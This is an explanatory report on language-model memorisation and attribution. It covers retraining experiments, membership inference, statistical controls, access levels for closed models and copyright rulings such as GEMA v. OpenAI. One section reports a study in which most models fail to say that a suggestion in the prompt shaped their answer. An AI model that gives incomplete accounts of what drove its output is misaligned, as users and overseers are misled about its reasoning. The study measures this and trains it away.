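Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, object to using completion as proof that a text was in the training data. They trained models on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages and checked the first 50 tokens of every document. A sequence counted as completed if the model, given the first 25 tokens, produced the other 25 exactly under greedy decoding. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 151,598 sequences. They then deleted all of these from the data and trained a new model from scratch.

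When they deleted only exact copies, the new model still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences. They then used a much stricter filter, deleting any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a sequence on the list. This removed about 31% of all the training data, and the new model still completed about 1% of the sequences.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment of deleting exact copies from the training data, using a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The model completed 74.4% of the tested sequences without having seen them verbatim. The model, data and sequences differed from those in the earlier experiment, so the gap between 40% and 74.4% has no clear interpretation, but the effect is clearly not limited to one training run.

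To find out why some sequences survived, Liu and colleagues picked a few at random and searched the original training data for similar text. Every one had near-duplicates that the filter had missed. The printed examples include entries from a plant catalogue, the standard citation on a study-guide website and a page about surnames that differs only in the name. Under the strictest filter, the surviving sequences were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case of a model producing a distinctive passage that matched a deleted one by chance.

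In a second experiment, the researchers took texts too recent for the models to have seen, including part of a newspaper article, and fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. One kind of damage replaced tokens at random positions, and another switched letters between upper and lower case. The researchers could adjust the damage so that no version shared more than a short run of tokens with the original. A model with only 0.5 billion parameters could still reproduce one text exactly after training on versions with half the tokens replaced. Cutting the text into pieces surrounded by random tokens worked much less well.

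### What survives of the objection

Cooper and colleagues reply that near-duplicates of training text are effectively in the training data, since the model has seen the content. They define a passage as unseen only if no training text is within a chosen number of edits of it. Under this definition, completing a deleted sequence that has near-copies in the data counts as memorisation. They also point out that a result for one procedure does not carry over to claims checked against controls under another.

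This accounts for most of the 40%, and Liu and colleagues' own search supports it. The damaged versions in the fine-tuning experiment also clearly contained the information in the text, even though they shared no long string with it. The two groups disagree less than the exchange suggests. Liu's conference slides, *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?* (2025), reproduce a draft page of the paper, which concludes that completing a sequence would still be "strong evidence" that it was in the training data, even though the sequence doesn't meet the formal definition.

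Three parts of the objection remain:

- **Exact wording:** Completing a passage does not prove that the passage itself was in the training data. A close copy, or several partial ones, may have been enough. How close a copy must be is also a choice. Liu and colleagues searched for texts within 20 edits, while the near-verbatim tests on books allow five, so a text could count as seen under one rule and unseen under the other.
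- **Deletion:** Removing every exact copy of a passage and retraining may not stop a model from producing it. A company that promised to delete a text would have to remove the near-copies too.
- **Predictable patterns:** A matched comparison deals with these only if the controls are equally formulaic. An unseen page of ordinary prose is a poor control for a table of moon phases, because any competent model would find the table easier to continue.

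The objection makes little difference for the *Gatsby* sentence. A model that completes it was very probably trained on the sentence or a close copy, though not necessarily on the novel itself.

### What the controls can get wrong

The test's accuracy depends on its controls. If they are harder to predict than the passage for reasons unrelated to training, the threshold will be too low and the test will wrongly report memorisation more often than its stated error rate. The threshold will be too high if some of the controls were in the training data, and the test will then miss memorised text.

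The second problem occurred in the Wikipedia test, where 12 of the 5,000 controls contained text from before the cutoff. At the strictest setting, where a passage must score higher than every control, removing those 12 raised the estimated share of memorised passages from 0.44% to 3.06%. This error at least makes the test more conservative. The first problem is more dangerous, and it's harder to detect because there is no list of the ways in which two sets of texts might differ.

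Some texts have no good controls. Cooper and colleagues give the example of the Sherlock Holmes stories, since there will be no new ones by Arthur Conan Doyle. *Gatsby* has the same problem. A researcher could use recent literary fiction as the control, but if the model predicted Fitzgerald's sentence better, some of the difference might come from his style. Style is unlikely to explain a probability of 35%, but it matters more for passages just above a threshold.

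A non-significant test result neither supports nor refutes the claim that a model has memorised a passage. A longer prompt or a different decoding scheme might elicit the passage, or the model might have memorised it too weakly for any prompt to elicit it.

The guaranteed false-positive rate is also an average over many possible sets of controls. For one set of 5,000 and a target of 0.1%, the true rate would usually be between 0.03% and 0.20%. The rate applies to each passage separately, so testing 5,000 unseen passages at 0.1% would produce about five false claims. To keep the chance of any false claim among them below 0.1%, a researcher would need about five million controls. A less strict correction, which limits the expected share of false claims among all claims, needs far fewer.

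### The weakness of membership inference

Membership inference is the task of determining if a particular text was in a model's training data, whether or not the model can reproduce it. The conformal test is formally a kind of membership inference that compares the text with other texts on a single model. The best-known strong method, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), instead trains many reference models, some with the text and some without, and checks which group the model under test resembles on that text.

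Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, gave LiRA nearly ideal conditions. They trained more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each on a random half of a larger pool of web text. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that LiRA ranks a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. In typical training, where the model sees each text once, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The AUC for the largest model was 0.553.

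Repetition made the attack more effective. Training a 44-million-parameter model with two passes over half as much text raised the attack's AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. An attack with that AUC would still misclassify many individual texts, and only the developers of a current commercial system could train the reference models needed to attack it.

Attacks that need less compute use only the model under test. Several studies reported an AUC of about 0.8 for these attacks, but used unseen texts written after the model's training cutoff. As Hayes and colleagues point out, newer texts differ from older ones in other ways, so an attack can succeed by detecting a text's age. When researchers split the texts at random, these attacks often did little better than guessing.

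The controls in the Wikipedia test also come from after the cutoff, so the same criticism applies in principle. An article from 2024 may mention people and events absent from the model's training data, which would make its text harder to predict. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that some difference between the groups can remain. A random split would be better, but their test is less vulnerable to this problem because it makes a claim only about the few passages with extreme scores, whereas the AUC depends on the ranking of every text.

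Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily LiRA, a membership inference attack, identified a text as training data and how easily the model could be made to produce it. Most training texts leave only a faint trace in the weights, and membership inference is weak because it is meant to detect all of them. Its poor performance is therefore not a reason to doubt the extraction of a long, distinctive passage. A successful membership test also does not mean that the model can reproduce the text.

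### Controls for heat maps

The conformal test works with any score, as long as the researcher chooses the score before looking at the results and computes it the same way for the passage and the controls. Researchers could therefore use the test with scores from other attribution methods.

Maps of passage probability have already passed a comparable test. Cooper and colleagues drew a heat map of *The Hunger Games* that colours only text above a threshold set by a control book, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, so the model predicts all the coloured text better than any new text in the control book. An ordinary heat map of token probabilities has no such threshold, so a reader who sees fifty dark tokens still needs to know how often fifty tokens of comparable unseen text look equally dark.

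The layer-by-layer curves in LogitTrace had only a partial control, because the clean questions came from newer sources. The curves could therefore differ because of the questions' sources rather than memorisation, as with the membership attacks that need less compute. A stronger control would be new questions by the same writers, at the same difficulty and in the same format.

### Controls for circuits

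Stoehr and colleagues, like Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, compared passages a model recites with passages it fails to complete. A component that is active only in the first group could be part of recall, or could just help the model predict confidently.

The right control is unseen text that the model predicts equally well, such as new entries in a familiar template, number series, or new text copied from the prompt. Suppose that ablating a circuit lowers the log probability of a memorised passage by 8. A researcher could ablate the same circuit on 99 of these control passages. If the log probability falls by at least 8 on 30 of them, the p-value is 0.31, and the circuit probably supports confident prediction in general.

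These controls are imperfect. Unseen prose is almost never as predictable as a memorised page, so the controls have to be formulaic or copied text. Twin models like those of Huang and colleagues avoid this problem because only one twin has seen the passage. A circuit that has the same effect in both twins is not specific to the memory of the passage. But twins can differ by chance, so the comparison needs many passages, including some withheld from both models.

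### Controls for influence scores

A search for influential documents always returns a highest-scoring document, even for a passage that was not in the training data. To establish a baseline, a researcher could run the same search for 99 matched passages from outside the training data and record the top score for each. If the top score for the *Gatsby* sentence is no higher than many of these, it is not good evidence that the top-scoring document is a source of the sentence.

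Gradients shrink as a model becomes certain of a passage, so scores that compare only gradient directions suit this test better than raw scores. If a passage passed, it would have an unusually strong link to some document, but that link could be a shared topic or style.

Retraining the model without the document and its near-copies can also give a p-value. The test compares the retrained model with 99 others, each retrained without an equally large group of similar but unrelated documents. If the probability of the passage falls further in the first model than in any of the 99, p is 0.01. This takes a hundred training runs, which is infeasible for a large model.

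Bordt and Pawelczyk's approach could reduce the training required by putting many experiments into one run. They carried out ten experiments while training a single model on 210 billion tokens. Together the experiments changed 1.8% of the data, and a check found very little interference between them. A similar run could test all three kinds of attribution. Researchers would collect 200 new passages, insert a random 100 into the training data, and keep the other 100 as controls.

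Choosing the inserted passages at random makes the two groups exchangeable by design, which splitting passages by publication date cannot do. The researchers would also know which documents contained each inserted passage. They could check whether heat maps separate the two groups, whether a proposed circuit matters more for the inserted passages, and whether influence scores identify the documents that contained them. The results would apply most directly to models of that size and to passages repeated about as often as the inserted ones.

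## What can be explained when the weights or training data are closed?

Researchers can study memorisation closely in Pythia and OLMo because the developers published the weights, the training data and checkpoints saved during training. Most commercial developers publish none of these. In January 2026, researchers reported obtaining long near-verbatim passages of books from commercial models. An outsider trying to explain why a model produced such a passage may have only the model's output to examine.

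### What each level of access permits

Each row of the table adds to the access in the row above.

| Access | What becomes possible | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Comparing outputs with known texts, counting how often a passage appears, changing the prompt to see what happens | The probability of passages that rarely appear |
| Output probabilities | Heat maps, passage probabilities, precise deletion scores for the prompt | The computation inside the network |
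| Weights | Gradient and relevance scores, the logit lens, ablation, patching, attribution graphs | The documents from which the model learned the passage |
| Weights and training data | Text matching, influence estimates at the final weights, retraining without chosen documents | What the model had learned at earlier points |
| Training checkpoints | Gradient tracing, comparing the model before and after it saw a passage | The exact effect of each training step, unless the developer also saved the optimiser state |

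A researcher who can see only outputs has to estimate probabilities by repeating the prompt, which takes a great many runs if the model rarely produces the passage. The researcher can still compare the passage with matched controls, but the score is much coarser.

The software around a commercial chatbot's model may also add hidden instructions to the prompt, search the web before answering, or block outputs that match existing text. If the chatbot has fetched a page containing the *Gatsby* sentence, it may have copied the sentence from that page, and the user may not know the page was in the prompt. If a filter blocks the sentence, the model may still have memorized it.

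Output probabilities remove much of this guesswork if the interface returns the probability of every token in the passage. Some interfaces return only the few most probable tokens at each position, so the original token's probability is missing wherever that token ranks lower.

A text search needs the training data but not the weights, so the levels of access do not form a strict order. OLMoTrace can search the training data of Ai2's OLMo models only because Ai2 published them. When the training data are closed, the nearest substitute is to search a public web archive, but a match there is weaker evidence that the model was trained on the text.

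### Can a model say where its words came from?

The easiest way to get an explanation is to ask the model itself, which requires no special access. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations are accurate. They gave models questions with a suggested answer in the prompt, and asked them to end each reply with a line naming the information they had relied on, or "none".

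To test whether a suggestion had influenced a model's answer, the researchers asked the same question four more times without the suggestion. If the model had originally given the suggested answer, they counted the suggestion as influential when at most one of the four new answers matched it, and as non-influential when at least three did. They dropped cases with two matches. They also counted a suggestion as non-influential if the model had not followed it.

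Accuracy here has to cover two kinds of error, leaving out an influential suggestion and crediting one that made no difference:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential suggestions named + share of non-influential suggestions not named)

A model that always or never names the suggestion scores 0.5. Eleven leading commercial and open models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them each named only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5.5 named 55% of the influential suggestions but also 23% of the others, so it scored ½ × (0.55 + (1 − 0.23)) = 0.66.

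The researchers then trained four smaller open models with a method they call CREDIT. Each model first answered the training questions in its own words. The researchers kept its reasoning and answer, replaced the last line with the correct one according to the counterfactual test, and fine-tuned the model on the result. This required no human labeling. The table gives the balanced accuracy for three of the models.

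| Model | All answers, before | All answers, after | Answers that agree with the suggestion, before | Answers that agree, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (distilled) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The fourth model rose from 0.62 to 0.85. The last two columns are the better test, because a crude rule can do well on the full set. A rule that names the suggestion whenever the answer matches it scores between 0.76 and 0.89, since a model seldom gives a suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced it. That rule is useless when the answer agrees with the suggestion, but the trained models still did clearly better than chance in those cases.

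The gain came from the counterfactual labels. Qwen3 8B's score stayed at 0.50 when the researchers shuffled the labels among the examples, and at 0.51 when they told the untrained model what counts as influence. A version trained to acknowledge influence in its reasoning scored 0.74 on the reasoning, but its final answers, which are what the user reads, stayed at 0.50. Training on user suggestions alone made the model worse at crediting other sources, and its score for software tool output fell from 0.72 to 0.53.

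The study tested only information supplied in the prompt, not whether a model can name the training documents behind an answer, and its questions had short factual answers rather than quotations. Its definition of influence also fits copying poorly. If the *Gatsby* sentence is in the prompt but the model would have quoted it without it, the correct label under that definition is "none", even if induction heads copied every word. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that information can reinforce an answer without changing it, and warn that users may take "none" as proof that the model answered from its own knowledge.

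### Training a model to name its documents

An ordinary model has little basis for naming the training document behind a sentence, because nothing in its training consistently links the text to a source. Source-aware training adds that link by attaching an identifier to each document, so that the model learns the text and the identifier together. In a second stage, the developer trains the model to answer questions and give the identifier of a document that supports the answer.

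Giving each of the 3.2 billion documents behind OLMo 2 32B Instruct a five-token identifier would add only 16 billion tokens, or about 0.3% of the training data. Learning the identifiers is harder, because the model has to associate billions of arbitrary codes with texts it may have seen only once. The developer also has to plan for the identifiers during training, so the method cannot explain the output of an existing closed model.

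A correct identifier is evidence that a document supports the output, but not that the model learned the output from that document. The model has learned to match identifiers to content, so it could learn a sentence from one document and give the identifier of another. If 900 documents contain the *Gatsby* sentence, the model might give any of 900 correct identifiers.

### What evidence have courts examined?

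Courts have had to judge closed models with much less access than researchers have to Pythia. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled largely in favour of GEMA, a German music rights society, in its case against OpenAI. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), concerns the lyrics of nine German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken".

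The main evidence was screenshots of GEMA's lawyers asking ChatGPT for each song's lyrics by title, and then for the chorus or a verse. The chatbot answered without searching the web, and OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics were in the training data. The court compared the outputs with the original lyrics and found the songs clearly recognisable, although the chatbot had altered the words. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4, one of the two models at issue, from the German chatbot, so nobody could repeat the tests on it there.

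OpenAI objected that the lawyers had provoked the outputs by trying prompts repeatedly and by setting up custom chatbots described as experts on song lyrics. To show what a user can provoke, it submitted a riddle with 13 clues, such as another word for "without breath" and the result of 6 times 6. Together, the answers formed two lines from the chorus of each of two of the songs. The court drew the opposite conclusion because the lawyers' short requests were nothing like the riddle.

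That reasoning is sound. The riddle put the words into the prompt one at a time, whereas a song's title contains very little of its text. The models did not search the web, so they could not have copied the lyrics from a fetched page, and the court considered the lyrics too long and complex to have been produced by chance. Repeated attempts affect how often a model produces a song but do not explain how it could produce one at all. Controls, such as requests for songs released after the models' training, would have strengthened the evidence, particularly for short or heavily altered passages.

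LG München I also describes a test for when the training data are unknown, which uses entropy and perplexity to measure how certain the model is of its output. This test is less reliable than the judgment suggests, because high certainty alone does not prove memorisation, but the court did not need it. The court also did not need to know how memorisation works or where in the weights the lyrics are. It compared the model with a JPEG image, whose information can be scattered through the file, and held that nobody has to identify a separate record for each song. Its finding therefore did not rely on circuits or influence scores.

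OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026), and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. In July 2026, the lower court also ruled against the music generator Suno, in an order covering five musical works and the chorus of a sixth (LG München I, 2026). The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court again found memorisation in the model, after hearing research on recovering training data.

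The High Court in London reached a different result in November 2025, when it held in the picture agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) notes that the Munich court relied heavily on computer science research in the OpenAI case, while the English court relied on technical experts. The Freelance describes the Suno ruling as directly contradicting the Getty one. But the courts applied different laws to different models, so both could be right about what the weights contain. Getty's appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

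When Lemley and Cooper (2026) reviewed the question in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, American courts had not decided whether a model can itself be a copy of a work. The question matters because, if the weights contain a copy, anyone who downloads them makes another, even if the model never outputs the work. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract. They count more than a hundred pending American lawsuits over generative AI, most of them about training. Lemley has represented AI companies in several such cases but had no clients as of July 2026.

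If they are right, the effort needed to obtain a text will become central evidence. For *The Da Vinci Code* and Llama 3.1 70B, a court that asks what is straightforward to extract would presumably start from the 12.3% of the book that can be extracted verbatim, not the 68.5% that shows signs of memorisation. It might decide that even the 12.3% took too much effort, at 100,000 attempts per passage.

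Effort is also an issue in the disputed *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* study, which generates 100 outputs for every excerpt. A book with 300 excerpts therefore yields 30,000 outputs, roughly 100 times as much text as the book. A match with any part of the book counts, and if the matching phrase occurs six times, all six places count as memorised. Cooper criticises the study for not reporting what this cost, but accepts that its longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real extraction. These matches are evidence of what the original weights held, but not of what an ordinary user of the commercial product would see, because the researchers had fine-tuned the models.

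### Paying authors for their influence

Some proposals would use training data attribution to share a model's revenue among the authors whose work influenced its output. This requires the highest levels of access in the table, so only the developer of a closed model could calculate the shares. Authors could not check them without an auditor who had the same access.

The calculation also takes a lot of computing resources. If TrackStar's storage grew in proportion to the training data, storing gradients for OLMo 2's 4.6 trillion tokens would take about 2,500 terabytes. The choice of method would also affect who gets paid, and a company could pick the one that benefits it most.

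Copies also complicate payment. If 900 documents contain the *Gatsby* sentence and three of them are copies of the novel, payments based on leave-one-out might be almost nothing for each of the 900. Under the Shapley value, identical copies would get equal shares, so the novel would receive a third of one percent and the websites that quote it nearly all the rest. To pay the author instead, somebody would have to group the copies by work and record who owns each work, because a list of influential documents doesn't include that information.

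Credit is easier to assign when the source is in the prompt. If a chatbot fetches a news article and quotes it, testing the effect of deleting the article takes only one extra run. For long verbatim passages, a developer could compare outputs with a register of protected works and pay for each match, without estimating influence. The Munich court's order against OpenAI comes closest to this approach. It requires the company to state how often and to what extent it used the nine lyrics, and how much revenue it earned from them.
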